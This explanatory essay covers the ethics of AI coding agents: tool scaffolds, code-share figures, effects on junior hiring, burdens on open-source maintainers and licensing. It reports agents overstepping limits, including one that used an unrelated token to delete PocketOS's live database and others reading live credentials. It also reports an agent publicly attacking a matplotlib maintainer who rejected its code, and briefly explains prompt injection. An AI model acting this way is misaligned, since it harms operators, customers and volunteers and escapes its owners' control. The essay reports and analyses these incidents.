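# The ethics of AI agents that write software and act on live systems

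## How a language model comes to act on other systems

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out successive actions towards a goal. A coding agent has tools that let it read, write and run software, and sometimes deploy it (put it into real use). The word "agent" is old in computer science and implies nothing about whether a system has a mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* that his field has for decades viewed all systems as agents, some of them very simple.

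The reach of AI agents has changed much more than the word "agent" has. Companies now connect language models to their code, customer databases and business servers. The abilities that let an agent repair such a system also let it damage one, or break into one that belongs to someone else. Many of the people it could harm have never used the agent, and some don't know it exists. The language model produces only text, so how it affects these people depends on how that text leads to actions on other systems.

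### From text to action

When OpenAI first connected ChatGPT to outside services, in March 2023, it described the starting point bluntly. All that a language model can do by itself, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, is "emit text"; the text may contain useful instructions, but some other process has to follow them. That other process is the scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that passes it information and carries out its requests. (Engineers also call it a harness.)

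A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details it needs. When a tool fits the task, the model requests it by writing a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and fills in the details. In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a user wants to ask Anya to coffee, and the model produces a call to a function named send_email, with a recipient and a message. The call alone does not send the email. Microsoft, which offers the same models to its own customers, told developers that the model can generate such calls but "it's up to you to execute them".

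*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the full cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the list of tools, a description of the folder the agent is working in and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The loop stops when the model returns a message without a tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. At the end, the user may read one sentence saying the job is done, though the real product is the changes made on the machine. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold also replaces a long history with a shorter version when space runs low.

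Apart from its training, the model's only information about the system it is changing is the text that the scaffold gives it, and each action depends on the output of the previous one. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material that an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction.

It also means that software enforces the real limits on what a model can do. A model can write any command, but the scaffold and the system receiving the command determine whether it takes effect. Codex tells its model about the sandbox, a closed-off area that restricts which files and network connections a command can touch. But Bolin points out that this sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user adds have to enforce their own limits, and the user is trusting that somebody built those limits.

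### One bug, step by step

A live system is one in real use, where actions affect real people, data or money. A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system.

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice whenever a customer pays with a gift card, and an employee asks a coding agent to fix the problem and deploy the fix. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes much the same steps as those below for this kind of request, up to the point where the agent saves its changes. The last two steps continue until the fix reaches the customer.

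| Step | What the model writes | What the scaffold does | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | A search for "gift card", then a request to open two files | Returns the text of the files | Nobody outside, if the files hold only code |
| 2. Test | A command to run the shop's existing tests | Runs them on an isolated copy; returns one failure | Nobody outside, if the copy holds no live credential |
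| 3. Edit | New text for six lines of one file | Saves the file | Nobody outside |
| 4. Test again | The same command as in step 2 | Runs the tests; all pass | As in step 2 |
| 5. Propose | A title and description for the change | Opens a pull request, with a credential for the code-hosting service | The colleagues who review it |
| 6. Deploy | A command to release the approved change | Updates the shop's server, with a credential for that server | Every customer |

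A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which reviewers check before accepting. With a careful set-up, step 6 is the first step that could affect an outsider. Before then, a wrong edit only wastes some of the shop's time. If the tax code is still wrong after step 6, customers pay the wrong amount.

Small changes in the set-up can move that point earlier. If the faulty lines belong to an open-source library, the pull request at step 5 goes to a maintainer, an often unpaid person who reviews changes to the project and keeps it working. If somebody has left the password of the real customer database in the test environment, the tests at step 2 can write to real orders, though the model's command looks as harmless as before. Even at step 1, unless the model runs on the shop's own machines, the scaffold sends the text of the files to the company that runs it, and a stray file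 of customer records would go along with the code.

The model does the same thing in each of these cases, but the harm it can do depends on the system around it. This is the reason for the rule of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task requires. The agent in the example needs to read code, run tests on a copy and open a pull request. It needs the server credential only because the employee asked it to deploy, and the shop could have a person do that step instead.

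Least privilege limits what an agent can access, but it does not make the agent's skills harmless. Those skills are dual use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes. For example, searching unfamiliar code for a flaw is the first step in both repairing software and breaking into it.

### How models got their tools

The first well-known code model, Codex (not the later agent of the same name), had none of this machinery. It suggested code, and a person read the suggestion and used it or discarded it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the model. OpenAI had trained a GPT model further on public code from GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, until it could write a short Python function from a description. The largest version solved 28.8% of the test problems with a single attempt. Given a hundred attempts per problem, it produced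 at least one correct answer for 72.3%.

The researchers added a hazard analysis, hoping such analyses would become normal for major machine-learning projects. They listed over-reliance first, because Codex could suggest code that looked right but did something else, and novices would be most likely to miss it. They also considered insecure code, bias, jobs, energy use and copyright. Their tests suggested that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malicious software, but they expected this to change with stronger models and asked for continued study. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) described OpenAI's fuller framework for such models in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, and wrote that the models' effects on safety were not yet known or remained to be explored.

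Much of the 2021 advice assumed that a person would decide whether to run the code a model wrote. Qualified operators were to review the code before running it, and the user kept "complete control over editing and acceptance", but within two years this human control had become optional.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023, with restrictions. Its browsing plugin could fetch web pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter ran programs in a sealed environment without internet access. Plugins from other companies let ChatGPT also book travel or order groceries for a user. OpenAI's red teamers, testers who attack a product before its release, had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent email and bypass safety restrictions. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop". About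 a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier, a service that links more than 5,000 apps. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* described this as a sign that competition was outweighing caution, and said OpenAI's move had probably forced Anthropic to respond.

Function calling followed in June 2023 and probably mattered more than plugins. It let any developer who used OpenAI's models define tools for them, and OpenAI had trained two models to recognise when to call a tool and to write the call in the right form. Developers became responsible for the safeguards. OpenAI sensibly recommended that they take information only from trusted tools and have the user confirm any step with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but they could ignore this advice.

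That same year, hobbyists were building self-prompting loops. The best known, Auto-GPT, fed a model's output back to it as the next prompt, so that it kept working towards a goal without a person typing in between. Early versions were unreliable. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4* said the Auto-GPT team saw clear gains in accuracy after switching to function calling, but called this anecdotal.

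*LLMs and Tool Use* (2023), by the computer security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, gave an early warning about the dangers of giving models tools. It sorted tools by what they let a model do. Tools that look things up, calculate or read sensors carry modest risk. Tools that can send messages to people other than the user, or move physical objects such as locks, carry much more. Combining the two kinds makes each more dangerous. In the paper's example, a model finds a person's phone number, records their voice on a call, impersonates them to their bank, resets the password and empties the account. Each step needs only a simple tool, and the harm comes from the sequence. Microsoft researchers were then planning to offer models a catalogue of millions of tools, which Schneier and Sanders compared to "letting a toddler loose in a weapons depot". They suggested that sensitive transactions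 might require a verified human, even if this added some friction, and worried that people would push their responsibilities onto machines.

They also admitted that nobody yet knew how well such attacks would work, since language models "weren't built specifically for the purpose of operating tools". That reservation was already becoming outdated, as the training behind function calling shows. Their way of sorting tools has a different problem, which is that it works only when each tool does one thing. A coding agent's main tool is usually the command line, which it can use to look up a fact, send a message or delete a database, depending on what it types and what the sandbox allows. Anyone applying their distinction now has to apply it to credentials and network access, because they can no longer judge much about what an agent can do from its list of tools.

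The remaining obstacle was the tedious work of writing separate software to connect each new data source. In November 2024 Anthropic removed much of that work by publishing the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to data and tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, the database system Postgres and others. Linking a model to a company's database, previously a small programming project, became more like installing software. Codex's sandbox does not cover added tools of this kind, so they need their own safeguards.

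Coding agents became mass products in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February, and OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April. Until then, most programmers who used a chatbot copied and pasted its code from one window to another. This was slow, but it made them look at the code.

### How much code models now write

Developers' own figures suggest that AI's share of new code has risen very fast. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share before February 2025 in the low single digits.

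Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% do not show that Anthropic is slightly ahead, because the two companies counted different things. Both also sell the tools in question and did their own counting. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Google's figure covers new code that is "AI-generated and approved by engineers". That wording leaves open whether a line that an engineer accepted from an autocomplete tool counts the same as a change that an agent made alone. Anthropic defines its figure more specifically, as lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It concedes that its attribution has gaps and that other automatic processes produced some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have also quoted 90% or more, but that number includes scripts and experimental code.

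Neither company is typical. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive had put the share of his company's code written by AI at about 30% in April 2025. It also reported that a study in the journal *Science* had found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions in its sample of US code on GitHub. The *Science* figure is the only one here that a company did not report about itself, but AI use is changing so quickly that the figure is already out of date.

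The share of lines written by AI is a poor measure of what agents contribute. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity over quality. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that by October 2026 Pichai, Google's chief executive, was calling his own 75% figure "like meaningless" because, he said, AI now influences every part of the code his engineers touch. He preferred to cite a 30% rise in code submissions and a one-third fall in rollbacks (changes that engineers have to reverse) over the four weeks after Google launched a new system called Argon. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* rightly objects that four weeks of data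 do not show how much of the improvement is due to AI or whether it will last.

The figures show only that most new code at two of the largest developers now starts as a model's output. None of them measures how often an agent also held the credential for step 6.

### Mistakes, misuse and overreach

An agent can cause harm through mistake, misuse or overreach. It makes a mistake when it tries to do what its operator asked and gets it wrong, as when it misreads the tax rule and the shop overcharges its customers. A person can misuse it, for instance by telling it to find a way into a rival shop's systems. It overreaches when nobody intends harm but it takes an unauthorised action to complete a legitimate task. An action is unauthorised if the agent's operator or the owner of the affected system has not permitted it. If the shop had withheld the server credential, and the agent had found a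 copy in an old file and used it to deploy the fix, that would be overreach even if the fix were perfect.

OpenAI's plugin announcement listed mistaken actions, misaligned actions and the increased powers of "bad actors" as risks of giving models tools. The distinction between mistakes and misalignment goes back to the Codex researchers, who drew it with two experiments. In one, they asked Codex to write functions that chained together simple operations on a piece of text, such as making it lowercase or dropping every third character. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three, because Codex was not able to do the longer tasks. In the other, they gave it prompts that already contained subtle bugs. Codex then wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt told it to write correct code, and the gap widened with the size of the model. They called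 the second result misalignment because the system is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it. The quotation marks are theirs, and sensible, since Codex had probably just learned to continue text in the style in which it began.

Overreach is narrower than misalignment as the Codex researchers define it, because their definition can include writing poor code, which crosses nobody's boundary. But it raises the same practical difficulty of finding out why the system acted as it did. If an agent deletes a live database, it may have mistaken it for a test copy, or it may have had every sign that the data was real and deleted it because it stood in the way of the task. The damage is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires a record of what the agent had read before it acted and, ideally, a rerun with the confusing detail removed, which is roughly what the Codex researchers did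 with their buggy prompts.

Mistakes, misuse and misalignment need to be distinguished because their remedies differ. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, but it will be at least as open to misuse and more useful to the person misusing it. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the 2021 paper on Codex, expected misalignment to get worse as models improved, although it extrapolated from a single trend in models that are tiny by present standards. A company that responds to every incident by waiting for the next model is therefore treating all harm as if it came from mistakes.

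Some incidents involve both misuse and a mistake by the agent. When a stranger plants an instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the stranger has misused the agent, and the agent has made a mistake about whose instructions to follow.

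## Who gains and who loses when agents write software

Even an agent that makes no mistakes and stays within its permissions changes who gets software, who earns a living writing it, and who has to deal with what the agent produces.

The argument for automation starts with the high cost of programmers, which keeps much useful software from being written. A charity that needs a booking system, or a biologist with ten thousand badly labelled files, usually makes do with a spreadsheet. A coding agent lets them describe the program they want and get one that runs. Maintenance should improve too, because companies put off dull jobs such as replacing outdated components, and agents can do these cheaply. If so, most of the gain goes to people who use software, who far outnumber programmers.

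### How much of the new code reaches anyone

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's internal records to help work out when each adopted an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because so many other developers were already using AI privately when the adopter started that they made a poor control group.

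Developers who had adopted all three of autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that finish a task alone made 180% more commits (saved bundles of related changes). The increase was smaller at almost every stage closer to the user. Lines of code rose to about 17 times the earlier level and pull requests to 2.5 times, but the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and releases, the packaged versions that users install, rose by 30%.

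Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rise by about 140%, which is a fairer number to compare with 30%, though the gap is still very large.

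Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the people who still have to review, merge and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at each stage. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below one means that even unlimited code has a limited effect. For example, if code and human effort counted equally in a stage and human effort stayed fixed, doubling the code would raise that stage's output by about 21%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by 26%.

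The researchers also looked for the extra software in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though barely on one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them, and a growing share of new apps don't attract even a modest audience. The data don't show whether many of the additional apps are poor or people need more time to find them.

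None of this shows whether the charity is better off. A booking system that one organisation uses never appears in an app store, and the study leaves out software that companies write for themselves. It also doesn't measure quality directly, so it provides little evidence about maintenance. Developers also chose when to adopt these tools, and somebody who installs an agent at the start of a busy project would have written more code anyway. The researchers matched developers on their previous twelve weeks of activity and ran placebo tests with non-AI tools, which reduces this concern.

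Randomised trials avoid that problem, but most of them tested older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering 4,867 developers. Those with access to an autocomplete assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

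METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, took 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust productivity estimates that rely on programmers' own reports.

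The 2025 trial, which found a slowdown, is out of date because it used models from early that year. METR ran a larger version from late 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Among developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks with AI took about 18% less time, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered this figure unreliable, largely because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true gain is likely to be larger. But the two trials together still do not measure how present agents affect developers' speed.

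### Fewer first jobs

If fewer people can produce the same software, the first people affected may be those who have not yet been hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up an occupation's tasks, and divided them into five groups.

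Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, at 89% of its starting level instead of 110%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them any faster than others, so the gap opened because employers hired fewer young people.

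Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and the 19% should not be read as the number of jobs AI has taken, because the gap shrinks when they adjust for other factors. When they compare only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers is about 18%. Adjusting for how much of an occupation's work people can do from home reduces it to 15%, while adjusting instead for the share of college graduates reduces it to 9%. Adjusting for both, and for interest rates, reduces it to 8%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The education result is hard to interpret because graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

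The main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home, and the correlation between the two rankings of jobs, by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work, is 0.77. Taken separately, each predicts a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the analysis includes both, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect mostly disappears. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired fewer juniors, relative to similar firms.

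This is plausible because juniors need supervision and learn by being near people who know more, so an empty office makes them more expensive to manage and slower to become useful. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, has seen the same thing happen, but the study did not persuade him. He told Fortune (2026) that it has only "very indirect measures of remote work" and even weaker measures of AI.

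The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work as a control, and most of the gap remained. But they counted young people in American jobs up to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires in four countries and stopped in 2025. AI could have begun to matter late in that period. Lambert and Schindler say they do not rule out strong effects of AI on labour markets.

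Timing is part of the dispute. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming notes that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, finds that hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in the industries and states most exposed to AI, and that their employment fell 12% over ten quarters. This confirms the pattern in government records, but such an immediate fall is hard to attribute to AI, because ChatGPT in late 2022 could not open a file or run a program, and few employers could have reorganised around it within weeks. The better evidence for an AI effect is that the gap in the payroll data kept widening through mid-2026 and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them,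 a pattern that remote work would not obviously produce.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's household survey for June to August 2026 and found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers. They also found no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The results held when they included people who want a job but are not counted as unemployed. They did find some evidence of a link with remote work. Their result is compatible with the payroll study, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a warehouse counts as employed in both. That graduate has still lost something, but less than the phrase "AI is taking jobs" implies.

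Some white-collar occupations have probably become harder to enter, and AI is one of at least two plausible causes. Coding agents cannot be the only cause, because the gap in the payroll data remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and asked them to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Half were told that the work was standardised, and half that it needed judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Rost and Stephany had also predicted that firms would want additional experienced staff to supervise AI, but managers expected AI to reduce hiring of experienced workers too, though by less than hiring of beginners. These are stated intentions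 rather than actual hiring decisions, but they suggest that AI will first replace the simple work on which beginners used to learn.

### Where future supervisors would learn

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes what happens in industrial plants when machines take over such work. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over in an emergency demands more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day, yet the operator now gets less practice. The arrangement works at first because the original supervisors used to do the job by hand, but their successors lack that experience.

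The engineers who review agents' work today mostly learned by writing small features, breaking things and having a colleague explain what went wrong. If agents write the small features and companies therefore hire fewer beginners, the people expected to supervise agents in fifteen years will have had much less of that experience.

A small trial supports one step of the argument. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes how Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software developers a learning task and randomly chose which of them could use AI. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. Participants who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to delegate, so they may have been weaker or less interested developers to begin with. The trial tested learning over only one task, so it does not show that a programmer who spends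 five years with agents ends up worse than one who does not.

How much people learn when they work with AI seems to depend heavily on how they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than the control group on practice problems, but 17% worse on an exam without the tutor. The paper also reviews a trial in which 968 participants practised empathic communication. Those who did the practice themselves while an AI judged and guided them improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Neither trial involved programmers, but they suggest that a company could set up a junior developer's agent to criticise the junior's code before offering any of its own. The junior would produce less in the short term, which is presumably why few companies will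 do this unprompted.

Programmers who rely on agents risk losing the ability to check code, which they still need because a language model's output has to be checked. Compilers also made a skill rare, but without much harm. Hardly anyone now writes the machine-level instructions that a compiler produces from ordinary code, and compilers follow fixed rules so reliably that few people ever need to check their output. If agents become as dependable as compilers, there will be less reason to worry about losing the skill of checking. But Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators almost never get to practise on a real failure.

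Individual companies have little reason to make that investment. In Lambert and Schindler's model, a junior is worth hiring for the work they do now and for the senior employee they may become. An agent that does the junior's present tasks reduces the first value, and remote work reduces the second because it slows learning. The remaining value depends on the junior staying, but they may leave for a competitor once trained, so each company would prefer that another did the training. This problem exists whichever side is right about the 19%. Lambert and Schindler argue that better management could fix the harm from remote work, but that more drastic policies would be necessary if AI were the main cause.

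### Costs that land on maintainers

Employers choose whether to use agents, and pay for them. Open-source maintainers don't have that choice, because anyone can send them a pull request or a bug report and expect an answer. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) counts maintainers among the groups that hacking agents affect, and stresses how much cheaper attacking has become than defending. A similar imbalance exists even without an attack, because generating a bug report costs a few cents, while checking whether it is true can take an expert most of a day.

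The clearest case is cURL, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid bounties for reports of real security flaws, in total more than $100,000 for 87 flaws. For years, more than 15% of reports were valid. Then people began submitting reports generated by language models. These were long and fluent, and often described flaws in code that did not exist. During 2025 the valid share fell below 5%.

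When 15% of reports identified real flaws, the team had to read about seven to find one, and when the share fell to 5%, it had to read twenty. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that each report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team for half an hour to three hours each. They could not skip the dubious ones, because a real flaw in cURL would affect a large part of the internet. Stenberg tried public ridicule and bans. He stopped offering bounties at the end of January 2026, saying he wanted to remove the incentive to send in badly researched reports.

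By April, Stenberg said, the worthless reports had stopped and the project was getting very good ones, almost all of them written with the help of AI. The end of the bounties may explain the change, but AI tools also got much better at finding flaws during those months, and one project's experience is not enough to separate the two causes. Even in September 2025, with the bounties still in place, a researcher who used AI tools and checked what they found sent cURL a list that led to dozens of fixes.

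Stenberg said the better reports were arriving faster than ever and put the team under serious load, since every real flaw needs a fix, a test and a public notice. This work makes cURL safer for its users, but those who gain are mostly companies that ship it without paying for it, while a handful of maintainers do the extra work. Asking reporters to verify their findings helps only with false reports. To help with the real ones, the companies that benefit would have to contribute money or staff.

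A stranger's agent can also harm a maintainer in ways other than taking up their time. In February 2026, an agent with the GitHub account name MJ Rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, with a small change intended to make some code run faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the project required a human who understood each contribution and had set this task aside for newcomers.

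The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name and linked to it in the pull request discussion. It had gone through his past contributions and argued that he was a hypocrite because he had submitted speed improvements himself. It also accused him of prejudice and attributed the refusal to insecurity and a wish to protect his position. After others objected, the agent posted an apology. Its operator later came forward anonymously, described the project as a social experiment, and denied ordering the post or reading it before it went up. The operator also released the agent's standing instructions, which included holding strong opinions and not backing down.

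No outsider can confirm the operator's account, and a person could have written the post or asked for it. If the account is accurate, the agent did not use stolen credentials or break into any system. It had permission to write on its own blog and, like anyone, to comment on GitHub. Rules about access to systems would not have caught this, because the agent damaged a man's reputation. Shambaugh responded calmly and in public, and later warned that the same method could work against somebody with something to hide. A maintainer who expects a personal attack after each refusal has a reason to accept bad code, which would harm everyone who uses the project.

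The refusal was a good decision. A fast agent could have finished every beginner's task in matplotlib in an afternoon, but the project would have gained some tidier code and lost the exercises it uses to train its next maintainers. The volunteers had recognized Bainbridge's problem and gave up a small improvement in the code to avoid it.

### Whose code the models learned from

Many maintainers already objected that companies had trained these models on their code without asking. Open-source code is free to use, but on conditions. The MIT licence, one of the most common, requires anyone who copies a substantial part of the code to keep the author's copyright notice. The GNU General Public License (GPL) also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. Code that a model generates normally carries no notice.

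In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, an assistant built on the original Codex model. In the case, Doe v. GitHub, the programmers claimed that the companies had broken the licences on their code and violated a part of US copyright law that forbids removing notices that identify the author. They did not allege ordinary copyright infringement. In 2024 the judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the claim about notices because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. The claim for breach of the licences survived. Tigar then let the programmers appeal his ruling on identical copies before any trial and paused the rest of the case. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed to hear the appeal.

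That appeal matters because a model can easily reproduce someone's function with trivial edits, such as a changed variable name. If the rule about notices covers only exact copies, it would not apply to that output, which the programmers say Congress cannot have intended. The companies reply that a notice belongs to a particular work, and that nobody has removed anything from that work unless the copy is identical. Whether training on the code was lawful is a separate question. Two federal judges found in 2025 that training models on books was fair use on the facts before them, but those cases did not involve open-source licences.

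The ethical dispute is wider than the lawsuit. Programmers whose code was used for training say that the licence conditions were all they asked for in return for their work. Credit helps an unpaid programmer build a reputation and often get a job, and people who chose the GPL did so to stop companies from building closed products on their work. These programmers also say that their silence didn't amount to consent, because nobody could have told them when they published that a model would learn from their code and then compete with them. Defenders of training answer that open-source licences deliberately allow anyone to use the code for any purpose, including profit, and that human programmers have always learned by reading other people's code. They add that verbatim copying is rare, and the 2021 paper on Codex reported it in less than 0.1% of outputs.

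The defenders are right that authors never owned the general methods in their code, and that crediting everyone who influenced a line would be impossible. Their case is much weaker when a model reproduces a recognisable passage. A rate of 0.1% is small for one user but produces many copies across millions of users, and credit is feasible here because software can compare the output with public code. GitHub has a filter that blocks such matches and a feature that shows the matching code's source and licence. A company that connects an agent without such a check may unknowingly ship GPL code in a closed product, and its obligations to the author would not depend on how the Ninth Circuit rules about notices.

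## How much access to give a coding agent

A good first step in deciding how much access to give a coding agent on a live system is to list everything it could read, change, delete, spend or publish with the credentials and connections in its reach, whether or not the task calls for it. The next step is to mark which of those actions are reversible and whom each would affect besides the user. The last is to remove any access the task does not need, since an agent that is only asked not to use the access still has it.

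For the online shop that charges sales tax twice, the list might look like this:

| What the agent could do | Can the shop undo it? | Who else it affects | Does the tax fix need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read code and settings files | No, once the text has left the shop's machines | Customers, if the files hold their data or a live password | Code, yes; live passwords, no |
| Change a copy of the code | Yes, the shop keeps the earlier version | Nobody | Yes |
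| Change live orders | Partly; a backup restores the record but can't recall a parcel | Customers | No |
| Delete the live database | Only from a backup stored elsewhere | Customers and suppliers | No |
| Spend money on servers or paid services | Rarely | Nobody | A small fixed allowance at most |
| Publish emails, posts or packages | No, others may already have copies | Anyone | Only the pull request |

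The effects of read access are among the hardest to reverse, though people tend to treat it as the safe permission. If an agent leaks a shop's data, the shop can replace any exposed passwords, but it can't make its customers' addresses secret again.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. The shop would discover a missing database within minutes, but it might not discover wrong tax totals until its last correct backup had expired. A backup should not count as a way to reverse a mistake if nobody has tried restoring it.

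### Access that comes with the user's account

The list is usually longer than people expect, because an ordinary computer gives permissions to accounts, not programs. If an employee starts an agent under her own account, the operating system treats its commands as hers. Unless a sandbox prevents it, the agent can open every file she can, including many it doesn't need to fix the tax bug, such as her family photographs, the keys she uses to log in to servers and any token another tool once saved to disk.

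Programmers have long given their other tools the same access without much trouble. A text editor won't search the disk for a server key unless someone wrote it to do so. But an agent produces its commands as it works, partly in response to what it finds, so it may use anything it can access.

*SNARE* (2026), a study of coding agents on harmless tasks, includes a request to move an old database to a new layout. All four agents in the example opened a file of live credentials and exposed its contents, though they could have used the credentials without reading them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists a report that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in a start-up founder's home directory. Few coding tasks need permission to delete a home directory, but an agent running under the founder's account has it by default.

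The remedy is to give the agent its own account, or a closed container that holds only the project's files, with credentials created for the task. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends this in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, along with a live record of the agent's actions. The advice is sound, though Check Point sells security products. A separate account also makes it possible to tell the agent's actions from the employee's afterwards.

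### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post written about 30 hours later, while the data was still missing.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do that and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and, according to Crane, did not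 know that it could also delete storage.

The agent sent Railway a single deletion call. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Deleting the volume, which held the live data, also deleted its backups, and the whole process took nine seconds.

The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer firms were missing from the restored database, though the payment company was still billing them.

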